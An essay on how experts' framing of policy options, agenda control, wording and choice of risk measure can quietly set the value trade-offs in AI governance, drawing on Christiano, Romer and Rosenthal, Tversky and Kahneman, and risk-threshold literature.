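# How experts' framing of policy options can set the goals of AI governance

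## What does it mean for citizens to set goals while experts supply facts?

In democratic theory, the division of labour between citizens and experts means that citizens choose the ends of public policy while experts supply the facts and the means. An end is something a society values for its own sake, such as safety or the relief of disease. Choosing ends includes deciding how much of one to give up for another. A means is a policy or technique that people choose because it serves an end. Philosophers developed this arrangement as a general answer to the worry that voters know too little to govern. It looks well suited to artificial intelligence (AI), where few people can judge what a new model might help someone do.

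AI governance consists of the laws, standards and company policies that steer how developers build and release AI systems. Before anyone can vote on or adopt such a rule, someone has to list the policy options, choose how to measure danger and decide how much danger is too much. Experts usually do this work, and many of them work for the companies that the rules would bind. If their choices go beyond technical questions and settle what a society values, experts are to that extent setting goals that citizens were supposed to set, and this could happen without anyone intending it.

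### The lay competence objection

The lay competence objection is that ordinary citizens know too little to decide technical questions well. Plato made a version of it in the *Republic*, arguing that people who understand politics better and have better characters should rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets beside it a less insulting version about time. Politics is difficult, but so are medicine and farming, and a society whose members all studied policy properly would get little else done. The economist Anthony Downs added in 1957 that voters have almost no incentive to study. One common estimate puts the odds of casting the deciding vote in a US presidential election at 1 in 100 million, so a voter gains almost nothing by spending an evening on tariff policy.

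In *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, the philosopher Thomas Christiano (2019) reports that over some sixty years of American polling, between 30 and 60 per cent of respondents got basic political questions wrong. He finds the figures sobering but doubts that they show what critics think they show. People do no better on questions about what is in their food or the tax rules they live under, he argues, but they still get by because they rely on others who know.

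That defends citizens' reliance on experts, but it does not make citizens able to judge policy themselves, and Christiano has never claimed that it does. He has written that knowledge of means takes "an immense amount of social science", and that citizens in general could acquire it only if society gave up the division of labor. His critic Jason Brennan quotes the passage in *Values-Only Voting?*, published on Bleeding Heart Libertarians, and credits him for admitting this.

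### Christiano's answer

Christiano (2015) says in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* that he set out in *The Rule of the Many* (1996) to find a role for citizens that would leave them in the "driver's seat" without crowding out their jobs and families. His answer was that citizens choose the aims and everyone else in the political system faithfully pursues them.

Christiano developed the account in a later chapter, *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens* (2012). He defined the basic aims as "all the non-instrumental values and the trade-offs between those values", a definition that Ivanković quotes and examines in *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture* (2015). Non-instrumental values are the things people value for their own sake, including outcomes such as health and procedures such as rights. However, citizens may not choose aims that contradict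 the values on which democracy rests.

An aim in Christiano's sense must include trade-offs, which are easy to overlook. A voter who wants both cheap energy and clean air hasn't fully set an aim until she says, at least roughly, how much of one she would give up for the other. Christiano speaks of "trade-off schedules", and he requires citizens' choices to be determinate enough to guide policy.

Christiano accepts that some people probably reason better about values than others. But a society with many conflicting moral outlooks has no publicly acceptable standard for identifying them, and an official list of moral experts would favour some people's interests over others'. Setting goals also doesn't require much technical knowledge. *Democratic Justice, Argumentative Dialogue, And Political Legitimacy* (1998), an early discussion of the book, says citizens need a general ability to understand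 policies and institutions, and borrows Aristotle's remark that the person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder does.

Citizens rarely write down their own aims. Political parties and associations assemble packages of aims, and citizens mostly choose among them by voting or by backing one group over another. Ivanković compares this role to a consumer's. The packages are supposed to reflect what people want, because a party that ignores changes in its supporters' values will not last. Experts then work out policies that would achieve the chosen aims and reject proposals that conflict with the evidence, such as a promise to recall every copy of a program that anyone can download and keep. On Ivanković's reading, even Christiano's own account lets experts rule out aims as well as theories, provided they do so because of the evidence.

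What keeps the experts faithful? Prijić-Samaržija (2015), in *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy*, finds four mechanisms in the 2012 chapter:

- Solidarity: citizens have grounds to trust experts who share their political outlook.
- Overlapping understanding: an economist can explain much of a theory to a policy analyst, who can explain some of it to a politician or a journalist, who can pass part of that on to voters.
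- Competition: experts attached to rival parties look for one another's mistakes.
- Sanctions: experts who turn out to be incompetent or unfaithful lose credibility and posts.

These mechanisms are good at catching experts who pursue the citizens' aims badly, but they seem weaker against experts who decide what the aims are. A rival can show that a forecast was wrong, but nobody can show in the same way that a trade-off was wrong. A rival will object to a trade-off only if she notices it and holds different values.

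Prijić-Samaržija also pointed out that, on Christiano's original account, citizens could choose the aims and never learn whether anyone was pursuing them. Christiano now agrees that this version was "incomplete" and says citizens should have reasonable confidence that the system serves their aims. Brennan doubts they can. A yacht owner who knows nothing about sailing can see whether the captain has brought him to Bermuda or Haiti, but voters who elect a party to cut unemployment and then see unemployment double cannot tell whether the party failed or whether any other party would have done worse. Christiano replies that voters only need to learn when the relevant experts find that a party's science is bad, which takes far less knowledge than judging the science themselves.

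### Three claims about experts and ends

Brennan objects that citizens cannot do their share of the work. A different objection is that, even if citizens are fully competent about values, experts may be doing the citizens' share for them. Covert setting of ends means deciding between ends while making a choice that people present as purely technical, whether or not anyone intends to hide the decision. Christiano himself acknowledges that framing can threaten "the heart" of democratic decision-making, and Ivanković points out that somebody always has to design the ballot.

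People who press this challenge can mean quite different things by it, and the differences matter for how much evidence they owe.

They may mean only that experts influence people's goals, which is plainly true and consistent with Christiano's account. He expects citizens to rethink their goals once they see what a society pursuing them is like, and they will learn much of this from experts. A person who learns that a safety rule would delay cancer drugs by a decade may come to care less about the rule, but she still makes that choice herself.

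Saying that citizens set goals while experts supply facts may also mean that experts narrow the ends citizens can choose. Whether this is a problem depends on why an option is missing. Excluding an option that no one could carry out is appropriate. But if the people who drew up the list left off a feasible option, citizens chose freely among the rest without being able to choose a trade-off they might have preferred.

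The strongest claim is that experts choose the ends. To prove this, a critic has to show that the citizens' instruction fitted more than one policy, that the policies involved different trade-offs between valued things, and that experts picked one without putting the difference to the citizens or anyone accountable to them. If so, citizens are not in the driver's seat as Christiano defines it, because those trade-offs were theirs to make. Evidence that experts are influential or hold unusual opinions is not enough to prove the claim.

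### From an aim to a rule

Limits on AI come in two main forms. A risk threshold sets how much risk is too much, in terms of likelihood and severity. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers safeguards or a halt when a model reaches it. A risk threshold is like a cap on road deaths, while a capability threshold is like a cap on engine power.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects several of the many risk thresholds used in older industries. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. By 2024, AI companies had mostly defined thresholds by what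 a model can do instead, such as how far it could help someone acquire a biological weapon. Testers can examine a model's abilities, but estimates of the risk it poses are still very unreliable.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using a risk threshold to help set the capability threshold. A company or regulator would first state how much risk is too much. It would then map how a capability could lead to harm and look for the level of capability at which the estimated harm crosses that limit.

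Suppose an AI model helps chemists find new medicines but could also help a terrorist find new toxins. An assembly of citizens tells a panel of experts to prevent disasters without losing the medical benefits. The panel proposes that no developer may release a model that adds more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack killing over 1,000 people. (The figures here and below are illustrative.) The panel had to make three choices to arrive at this rule, even though it sounds like a technical version of what the citizens asked for.

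The panel narrowed which harms count. It replaced the citizens' word "disasters" with "attack", which leaves out accidents and slow harms such as a steady rise in fraud. The rule also leaves out the deaths of patients whom the model's medicines would have saved. This last omission is normal. Koessler and colleagues note that a risk threshold typically covers only harms, and that benefits are considered only when someone decides how high to set it. Half of the citizens' instruction is therefore missing from the rule's wording. At most, it figured in the panel's reasons for picking 1 in 10,000.

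*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) places decisions like this in the planning stage of risk management, before anyone has analysed any risks. According to the paper, this is when an organisation decides which impacts to emphasise, whom to engage with, how to measure success and what to count as acceptable.

**How to measure them.** The panel chose to measure the chance of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Suppose one model adds a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people, and another adds a 1 in 10 yearly chance of an attack that kills 100. Each adds ten expected deaths a year, but the panel's rule blocks the first model and allows the second. A rule based on expected deaths would treat them the same, and one based on the chance of any fatal attack would rate the second model 100 times riskier. The experts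 can agree on all these numbers, but the choice of rule depends on how much worse it is to lose 10,000 people at once than in scattered attacks, which is a question about goals.

Suppose a model would add a 1 in 2,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people, or five expected deaths a year, while its medicines would save 300 lives a year. The panel's line blocks this model, but a line at 1 in 1,000 would have allowed it. On these figures alone, blocking it makes sense only to someone who counts a death in a mass attack as at least sixty times as bad as a death from untreated disease. Some people may well hold that view, since a mass attack can damage a society in ways that illness does not. But Christiano reserves this kind of trade-off for citizens, and no citizen in this example saw it. The rule doesn't account for benefits, so if the medicines would save 3,000 lives a year,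 it would still block the model, and the implied ratio would rise to six hundred.

How a panel handles uncertainty can matter more than where the line is set. Suppose the experts' estimates for this model run from 1 in 500 to 1 in 20,000. A panel that uses the highest estimate will block the model even under the looser line, while one that uses the lowest will pass it even under the stricter line. Koessler and colleagues count the treatment of uncertainty among the value judgements behind any acceptable level of risk, along with how to weigh harms against benefits and how much the cost of safety measures should matter.

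No one can observe a 1 in 10,000 chance, so the panel then converts its limit into a capability threshold: developers must withhold any model that can guide a novice through making one of the toxins on a list. This conversion depends on guesses about how many people would try and how well society could respond. The finished rule describes what a model can do and leaves out deaths and medicines. Even if the panel hid nothing, a citizen who read the rule would reasonably take it for a technical specification. Koessler and colleagues warn that capability thresholds set without an underlying risk threshold may accidentally allow more risk from some dangers than from others.

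In the example, the panel narrowed the goals when it decided which harms to count. It chose between goals when it set the threshold, unless it sent that number back to the assembly or to a legislature with an explanation of what choosing it would sacrifice. Koessler and colleagues would want something like that, since they regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds and call for a discussion of how much risk society will accept. Practice can fall well short of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which rates developers' published policies on dangerous capabilities, gave one developer a zero for the process behind its risk tolerance. The raters found no evidence that the developer had asked the public what levels of risk people find acceptable.

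A defender of Christiano could reply that the instruction was too vague to count as an aim. It named two values without saying how to trade one against the other, so the citizens had not finished their part of the work. That seems right, but finishing it would take a lot of effort. They would have to weigh mass deaths against scattered ones and attack victims against patients, decide how cautious to be when experts disagree, and perhaps repeat this for each kind of danger. That could violate Christiano's second constraint, that the citizens' role should not be too demanding. His account allows parties and associations to reduce this work by including such weights in the packages they offer, which voters could then compare. But someone drafting a package would first have to recognise that a sentence about toxins and novices contains a trade-off.

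## How can whoever writes the options decide the result of a free vote?

Whoever drafts a package of aims for voters, or a list of options for an assembly, can change the outcome without misleading anyone. They can leave options out, and even voters who understand the remaining ones perfectly can only choose among those. They can also choose the wording, because people sometimes answer differently when the same options are described differently. Writers on democracy often call both of these framing, but they work differently, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the other.

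### Keeping options off the menu

In *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957), his presidential address to the American Political Science Association, Schattschneider called the definition of alternatives "the supreme instrument of power", a phrase he repeated in *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960). He argued that any society contains far more possible conflicts than it can fight over, so whoever picks the ones that politics will be about influences who gets power. College debaters can agree on the question before they argue, but politicians rarely can, because much of their fight is about what the question is. Schattschneider also thought that one of the surest ways to stop a conflict was to give it no arena. People in American metropolitan areas, for example, had plenty of frustrations but no institution that could act on them.

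In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) turned this idea into a criticism of how political scientists measured power, which was usually by looking at who got their way in actual decisions. They argued that people also exercise power when they help sustain values and procedures that keep an issue from coming up. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they called this practice of limiting decisions to "safe" issues nondecision-making.

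In his study of New Haven, Connecticut, Robert Dahl took the fact that a citizens' commission had never initiated or vetoed any of the mayor's proposals as evidence that it was virtually powerless. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the commission might have been so powerful that the mayor never proposed anything it would want to fight. They added that people can dominate a town in this way without realizing it, simply because nobody has ever seriously challenged them.

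Both explanations fit the same voting record. If an absence of conflict counts as evidence of hidden power, a critic can find hidden power anywhere. Dahl wanted proof from concrete decisions. That seems fair, but he need not have limited himself to decisions that were put to a vote. A researcher can also look for early drafts, or for options that officials estimated the cost of and then dropped. To show that a missing option mattered, a critic needs some evidence of this kind that the option was feasible and that people wanted it.

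### One proposal, take it or leave it

Someone can also control the menu openly. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analyzed what happens when only one person or body, the agenda-setter, can make proposals. They had local spending in mind, such as a school board that asks residents to approve its budget. The setter makes one proposal, and the voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, they get a fallback that the law has fixed in advance, such as last year's budget or no budget at all.

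The same reasoning applies to AI rules. Suppose strictness runs from 0 (no rules) to 100 (a near-total ban), and the status quo is 0. Five voters have ideal levels of 10, 30, 40, 60 and 80, so the median voter wants 40. Each voter prefers whichever option is closer to her ideal.

A voter whose ideal is *x* starts out *x* points away from what she wants, because the current level is 0. She will accept a stricter rule as long as it doesn't overshoot her ideal by more than *x*, so she accepts anything up to 2*x*. For the median voter this means anything up to 80. The two voters who want stricter rules than she does will accept those proposals as well, which makes a majority. Above 80 the median voter says no, and so do the two voters below her. Any single proposal between 0 and 80 therefore passes. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that a voter who is indifferent votes yes, so 80 itself just gets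 through.)

With the same voters holding the same values, a setter who wants 10 proposes 10 and gets it, and one who wants 75 gets 75 the same way. Only a setter with a more extreme goal has to compromise, so one who wants 95 settles for 80.

| Choice put to the five voters | Votes for the first option | Votes for the second option |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 75 or 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 40 or 10 | 4 | 1 |
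| 40 or 75 | 3 | 2 |

The setter who wants 10 gets it by a unanimous vote, even though four of the five voters would have preferred 40. A landslide is therefore poor evidence that voters got the policy they wanted, because almost everyone may have voted for it only to avoid the fallback.

If anyone may propose amendments and voting continues until no further change can win, the result is 40. A proposal of 40 beats a draft at 75 by three votes to two and a draft at 10 by four to one. Nothing can then replace 40, because the median voter and the two below her reject anything stricter, and she and the two above her reject anything laxer. This is the standard result for majority voting on a single scale, and Romer and Rosenthal use it as the competitive benchmark against which they compare their monopolist.

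Open amendment still leaves the setter some power if the setter can decide whether to hold a vote. A setter who wants 75 would allow the vote, because 40 is closer to her goal than 0 is. A setter who wants 10 would block it, because 0 is 10 points from his goal and an amended law at 40 would be 30 points away. Any setter who wants less than 20 would do the same. Where there are no rules yet, the power to prevent a vote is therefore most useful to people who want few rules or none.

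### Why the fallback matters

Romer and Rosenthal's most useful finding is that the worse voters find the fallback, the more a setter can extract by threatening them with it. If AI law already stood at 20, voters would pass only proposals between 20 and 60. The setter who wants 75 could get no more than 60, and the one who wants 10 could not move the law down. If the law stood at 40, no change would pass. A modest law already in force would therefore protect these voters from setters on both sides.

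Romer and Rosenthal show that most voters may be better off if an agency can raise a certain amount of tax without asking them. If it can't, rejecting its proposal means having no service, and voters will approve a bloated budget to avoid that. For the same reason, they doubted a reform then before the US Congress, which supporters hoped would cut waste by requiring legislators to review programmes from a base of zero every few years. If legislators couldn't bear to lose a programme, a fallback of zero might strengthen the agency that wrote the proposal.

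In another of their examples, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge and spend as much as possible doing it. Voters must choose between the department's plan and the existing bridge. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can win approval for a new one so expensive that every voter would prefer to spend less. The setter need not be greedy. Romer and Rosenthal describe the typical setter as an interested professional, such as a school superintendent, who may sincerely believe the community needs more of what he supplies.

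An AI safety specialist could be in the superintendent's position, and so could an engineer who believes that rules will slow down medicine. Citizens who vote for 10 over 0 have said they want some protection, but not how many medicines they would give up for more of it, because no one asked them to compare 10 with 40. The vote doesn't show whether the setter left out 40 because no regulator could have enforced it or because she preferred a different balance between safety and medicine. Anyone who wants to know whether she chose between goals has to look at what happened before the vote.

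### Rivals and repeated votes

The model rests on strong assumptions. Romer and Rosenthal consider a single vote in which everyone takes part and votes independently. The setter knows exactly what voters want, has no competitors and cannot change the fallback. The example above also assumes that voters dislike a rule that is too strict exactly as much as one that is too lax by the same amount. If the median voter minded strictness more, the upper limit would fall below 80, though she would still accept some proposals stricter than she wanted. Rosenthal (2012) later acknowledged in *The Setter Model* that the model imposes "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics.

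Competition is the assumption that matters most here, because Christiano relies on competing experts to keep one another faithful to citizens' aims. Suppose a second setter can put a rival proposal on the ballot and voters choose between the two. If one setter proposes 10 and the other proposes 75, voters pick 10, which is slightly closer to the median of 40. The stricter setter can win by lowering its proposal to 65. The laxer one can then win with 20, and the two keep adjusting their proposals until both are close to 40.

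Competition protects voters when the rivals want different things and at least one is willing to move towards the middle. It helps much less when the rivals want similar things. If one wants 70 and the other wants 75, the first proposes 70 and wins. The second could win only by offering something below 70, which she would like even less, so the process stops there. Competition has moved the result by five points and left it thirty points from the median. A contest between AI developers that all want light rules, or between safety researchers who all want strict ones, could easily end this way.

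New proposers may also find it hard to enter. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition for the setter's role would eventually bring the outcome to the median or leave some of the monopoly power intact. Lupia (1992) studied referendums in which voters know more about the status quo than about the new proposal and are unsure what the setter wants. He asked when such votes serve the majority and when they serve a well-organised minority that has gained control of the agenda. A credible endorsement can help voters, because a person who trusts a group can learn from its support whether a proposal is better than the status quo. But even voters who know which option is better cannot choose 40 if the ballot offers only 10 or 0.

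Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) found in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* that repeated votes can make voters much worse off, even though voters can turn down a bad offer and wait for a better one. In their model, a single setter makes a proposal in each of a fixed number of rounds. Whatever wins a round becomes the fallback for the next, and the policy that wins the last round takes effect. The setter cannot commit to future proposals, and the voters foresee everything that will follow from each vote.

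Their main example has four policies, W, X, Y and Z. The current policy is Z, which the setter likes least. She likes W best, then X, then Y. Three voters rank the policies as follows:

- Voter 1: Z, W, X, Y
- Voter 2: X, Y, Z, W
- Voter 3: Y, Z, W, X

All three voters prefer Z, which they already have, to W. The setter still gets W in three rounds by proposing Y, then X, then W. Voters who considered only the current vote would pass each proposal, because at least two of the three prefer Y to Z, X to Y, and W to X.

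Voters who look ahead do no better. In the first round, they know that accepting Y will eventually lead to W. They also know that rejecting Y won't keep them at Z, because the setter will use the two remaining rounds to move them from Z to Y and then to X. So they are choosing between W and X. Voters 1 and 3 prefer W, so they vote for Y, although Voter 1 ranks Y last. The voters make the same calculation in the second round. Everyone understands the game and votes sensibly, but the group still ends up with W, which every voter likes less than the starting policy, Z.

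This works when the setter can always find a next step that both she and a majority prefer to the current policy. Ali and colleagues call such situations manipulable. She usually can't find such a step on a single scale of strictness, which is why the setter who wanted 95 had to stop at 80. With three or more separate dimensions she almost always can, and then, given enough rounds, she gets her favourite policy from any starting point.

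Rules for AI have at least three dimensions, since a bill might cover safety testing, legal liability and public research funding. If the person who writes the options is losing an argument about testing, she could gain by adding liability and research funding to the bill. If she can also offer payments or local projects, three rounds of voting are enough for her to decide the result under majority rule.

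The result depends on a deadline. Ali and colleagues point to earlier models in which negotiation can go on indefinitely and the chance to reopen every decision severely limits the setter's power. They conclude that a setter benefits from inventing excuses for a deadline when none exists. A warning that AI rules must pass before the next generation of models arrives may be sincere, but it also gives an advantage to whoever drafts the rules.

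### Describing the same options differently

So far the voters have known exactly what they were choosing between. Wording matters for a different reason, which is that people's preferences can change with the description. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave the classic demonstration. They told 152 people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600, and offered two programmes:

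- Programme A would save 200 people.
- Programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one.

Programme A got 72 per cent of the choices and programme B got 28 per cent. A separate group of 155 people read the same story, but with the outcomes described as deaths. Under one programme, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. These are the same two programmes, since saving 200 out of 600 people means that 400 die. This time only 22 per cent chose the certain outcome and 78 per cent took the gamble.

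In a framing effect like this one, people choose differently because someone has described the same options differently. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the effect to a general tendency to avoid risk when outcomes look like gains and accept it when they look like losses. They also found reversals in choices about money, including choices with real money at stake.

The result has been replicated, although the original study probably overstated the effect. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the disease problem in 36 samples with more than 6,000 participants. They found a standardised effect of about 0.6, compared with about 1.1 in the original. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

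Some researchers doubt that the two descriptions are equivalent. "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be, which would make the certain option better in the first version than in the second. Mandel (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, found that the effect vanished once the wording specified exact numbers. Simmons and Nelson, on their blog Data Colada, found that the effect persisted after a similar change. Some of the shift may therefore come from how people read the sentences, but a ballot's wording could still affect the vote.

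The disease problem is awkward for the division of labour because it involves the kind of trade-off that Christiano leaves to citizens. People who choose between saving 200 for certain and gambling on saving all 600 are deciding how much risk of disaster to accept for a chance of saving everyone. If most of them choose one option when an expert describes the outcomes as lives saved, and the other when she describes the same outcomes as deaths, it is hard to say what they have told her to do.

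### Kelly's challenge and Ivanković's extension

In *Framing Democracy* (2012), Jamie Kelly uses findings like these to challenge democratic theory. According to Ivanković, Kelly is challenging theories that justify democracy partly because public deliberation tends to produce good decisions. Framing effects are systematic errors, so adding more voters will not necessarily cancel them out. Anyone who defends democracy on these grounds needs to explain how it overcomes framing effects.

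Kelly rejects the picture of voters as "passive, easily manipulated stooges", and accepts that public debate may be impossible without the simplification that frames provide. He also warns theorists against becoming so absorbed in what people are actually like that they can no longer criticise existing politics. His fairly modest proposals include judicial review and a separate review of risks, which would insulate some decisions from the worst effects of framing.

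In a later chapter, Kelly gives a more ordinary political example. A legislator can propose to raise taxes by 2 per cent over last year, or to maintain the previous year's 2 per cent rate of increase. If taxes also rose by 2 per cent last year, the two proposals are identical. Kelly expects the second to do better because people tend to favour whatever sounds like the status quo. Someone drafting AI rules could use the same trick by presenting a new licensing requirement as an extension of how governments already regulate aircraft and medicines.

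Ivanković argues that Christiano doesn't escape this challenge by handing technical work to experts. Experts save citizens time, but Kelly is writing about limits in how people think, which remain even when people have plenty of time. Citizens also still have to express their own values accurately, and they can get this wrong. Politicians, who respond to frames too, then have to interpret what citizens said.

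Ivanković's main objection is that Christiano's list of experts includes people who contribute specialist testimony to a debate but leaves out people who design the setting in which others choose. Following the behavioural economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, he calls these people choice architects. He calls those who shape political decisions democracy architects. Democracy architects could be psychologists advising a referendum commission, or public relations staff who have learned on the job what works.

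The people who write the options could also be the organisers of a meeting. Ivanković describes plenary sessions of the Occupy movement and of student occupations, where anyone could speak for as long as they liked and everyone had a vote. Critics said the sessions were less equal than they looked. The organisers had set the agenda beforehand, and they often put the items they considered important first, leaving others for the end of an exhausting evening. Participants could object, but only if they noticed the problem and were willing to spend even more of the evening on procedure.

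Someone has to order and word the options, so Ivanković wants the people who do this to be publicly known and treated like other experts. Rivals could criticise a loaded question, and a designer who missed an obvious framing effect could lose their job. He also wants citizens to take part in more direct deliberation, so that they get used to challenging how others frame questions.

These protections seem sensible, but they require the designer to know what an unslanted question would be. In the disease problem, neither wording is the distorted one. A designer who wants to recover people's authentic preference can't tell from the experiment whether it is the 72 per cent answer or the 22 per cent answer. Ivanković admits that he has little theoretical support for his view that people have a deep understanding of their own values underneath the framing. If he is wrong about some questions, the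 designer will be helping to create the preferences she reports on them.

### Can discussion undo it?

Experiments on discussion use two kinds of frame. One kind, used in the disease problem, gives logically equivalent descriptions. The other, used in most political arguments, emphasises different considerations, such as whether a rally is a matter of free speech or of public safety. Someone who changes her mind after hearing about public safety may simply have learned something. Druckman (2001) reviewed the evidence and concluded that citizens mostly use frames competently and with good reasoning, despite some isolated cases of incompetence.

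Druckman and Nelson (2003), in *Framing and Deliberation*, tested whether conversation weakens emphasis frames. Participants read an article about campaign finance reform that stressed either free speech or the influence of special interests, and some then discussed it in groups. Discussion eliminated the framing effect in groups whose members had read different versions, but made no difference when everyone had read the same one.

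Druckman (2004) extended this to logically equivalent descriptions, including the disease problem, in an experiment with more than 550 participants. He again found that hearing the opposing description, or talking in a mixed group, often reduced or eliminated the effect. Ivanković cites this experiment in support of his call for more deliberation. However, where framing effects survived, they could make people more confident in their choices, so a citizen who still holds a framed preference after a discussion may be harder to persuade than one who never joined it.

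Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, argued that earlier experiments had exaggerated the real-world importance of framing because most of them showed people only one side. When they tested competing frames on urban growth and on an extremist group's right to rally, competition changed the influence of framing but did not remove it. The quality of a frame mattered more than how often people heard it. This is encouraging if people judge quality by how sound the argument is, but they may also favour the more vivid frame.

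A frame's effect can also depend on the make-up of the group discussing it. In *Framing Public Discussion of Gay Civil Unions* (2005), researchers put 235 Americans into 50 discussion groups (17 conservative, 15 liberal and 18 mixed). Each group discussed legal recognition for same-sex couples, framed as a question of either marriage and special rights or civil unions and equal rights. The marriage framing tended to push liberal and conservative groups further apart. Groups said more, and expressed more ambivalence, in response to the frame their opponents would have chosen. So discussion didn't reliably bring people back to a neutral starting point.

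Together, these experiments suggest that deliberation is a reasonable but partial remedy for slanted descriptions, provided that someone in the room offers the other description. This is easy in the disease problem, where one participant only has to say that saving 200 people means letting 400 die.

Deliberation does much less to counter control of the menu. The five voters in the setter model could spend a week discussing AI rules and learn that four of them prefer 40 to 10. If the ballot still offers only 10 or 0, each of them should still vote for 10. Clearing up confusion cannot help them, because they were never confused. They could threaten to reject everything below 40, but if this is the last vote, the setter has no reason to believe them, because all five would rather have 10 than nothing. To make the threat credible, they would need a way to bind themselves to it, or another chance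 to vote and someone else who could make a proposal.

The voters mainly need the right to write "40" on the ballot themselves. Once they have that right, discussion becomes valuable because through it they might learn that 40 is an option and that most of them want it. Some mini-publics, groups of citizens chosen by lot to study an issue and make recommendations, have this kind of control over their agenda.

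Even then, people can only add options that occur to them. The Irish political scientist Eoin O'Malley helped to run a citizens' jury on Ireland's electoral system, and Equality by Lot's *Citizens' assemblies are open to manipulation* quotes his account. All the experts he and his colleagues invited favoured keeping the system. He writes that the organisers had not intended a particular result, but the jurors tended to follow the experts when the experts agreed, and there was less debate about the system's possible flaws than there should have been. This is one organiser's recollection, without a comparison group. But a jury on AI that heard only from specialists who agreed about the sensible options could also follow them, because jurors who were free to propose something else might not think of an alternative.

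## How does the choice of risk measure favour some aims over others?

Voters who have a complete, fairly worded list of options may still depend on experts to tell them how dangerous each one is. The experts need a risk measure, a quantity that expresses the size of a risk, such as expected deaths or money lost. Whoever picks the measure decides which bad consequences count and how much weight each one gets. The choice is partly political because people who value different things will want different measures.

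The psychologist Paul Slovic described the choice of risk measure as a form of power in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999). He argued that "whoever controls the definition of risk controls the rational solution", since one definition will make one option look safest or most cost-effective and a different definition may favour another. Slovic accepts that the dangers are real. But people have to decide how to add them up, and he wanted the public to help assess risks as well as decide what to do about them.

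"Controls" is a bit strong. Choosing the definition of risk gives someone power when reasonable measures rank the options differently. If one option is safer on every measure that anyone cares about, nobody gains much by choosing the definition.

### Deaths per ton and deaths per miner

American coal mining is a well-known case. The figures below come from Laird, in *Risk Assessment and Occupational Health*, except for the last two rows, which are calculated from the others.

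| US coal mining | 1950 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Coal mined (million tons) | 516 | 603 |
| People working daily | 483,000 | 144,000 |
| Deaths per million tons | 1.15 | 0.42 |
| Deaths per thousand miners | 1.33 | 1.81 |
| Tons per miner | about 1,070 | about 4,190 |
| Total deaths | about 600 | about 250 |

Deaths per ton of coal fell by more than 60 per cent, while deaths per miner rose by more than a third. Both figures are correct because new machines let each miner produce about four times as much coal. The country needed far fewer people underground, but the work became more dangerous for those who stayed.

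Suppose a regulator in 1960 had to decide whether to approve a machine that would replace half the miners and make the work riskier for the rest. If the aim is to produce coal with the fewest deaths for the amount mined, she should look at deaths per ton and probably approve it. If the aim is that nobody should have to face more than a certain level of danger to earn a living, she should look at deaths per miner and probably refuse. An adviser who gave her only one of these numbers would largely have chosen the aim for her.

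Kunreuther and Slovic (1997), in *Science, Values, and Risk*, use the case to show that the choice of measure depends on one's point of view. They suggest that deaths per ton suits a national point of view and deaths per employee suits a labour leader's, a contrast that the risk analysts Edmund Crouch and Richard Wilson drew earlier. Laird objects that this contrast makes the total look like the public interest and the miners' danger look like a special interest, although the public may also care about how risk is shared.

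AI developers face a similar choice. Suppose a company halves the number of dangerous answers per million conversations while the number of conversations quadruples. It can truthfully report that its model is twice as safe, even though twice as many people have received a dangerous answer.

### What expected deaths leave out

Kunreuther and Slovic report that experts tend to equate risk with expected annual deaths. An analyst calculates expected deaths by multiplying the number of people each outcome would kill by its probability and adding up the results. Members of the public usually include other factors in their idea of risk, such as dread, fairness, whether people can control the danger and what it could do to future generations. So an expert who tells the public that it has overestimated a risk may be correcting a mistake about probabilities or replacing the public's definition of risk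 with her own.

Suppose one AI project has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, and another is certain to kill 8,000 people.

| Measure | One-in-a-million chance of killing everyone | Certain loss of 8,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Chance of human extinction | 1 in a million | 0 |
| Chance that anyone dies | 1 in a million | Certain |
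| Expected lives lost, including people not yet born | 88,000 | 8,000 |

(The last row assumes that 80 billion people would otherwise be born in the future, and that losing 8,000 people now wouldn't change that number.)

Expected deaths don't distinguish between these projects, just as they didn't distinguish the rare large attack from the frequent small ones in the earlier example. One person might think extinction is especially bad because nobody would be left to recover. Another might prefer a gamble that will almost certainly hurt nobody to 8,000 certain deaths. Expected deaths can't capture either view, so an analyst who reports only the first row overrules both, probably without meaning to.

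A US National Academies report makes a milder version of this point. Single summary measures can simplify large amounts of data, but they may not satisfy people who believe that certain individuals deserve special protection or that certain injuries are especially important to avoid. The report mentions separate estimates for each kind of harm as one way to take such concerns into account.

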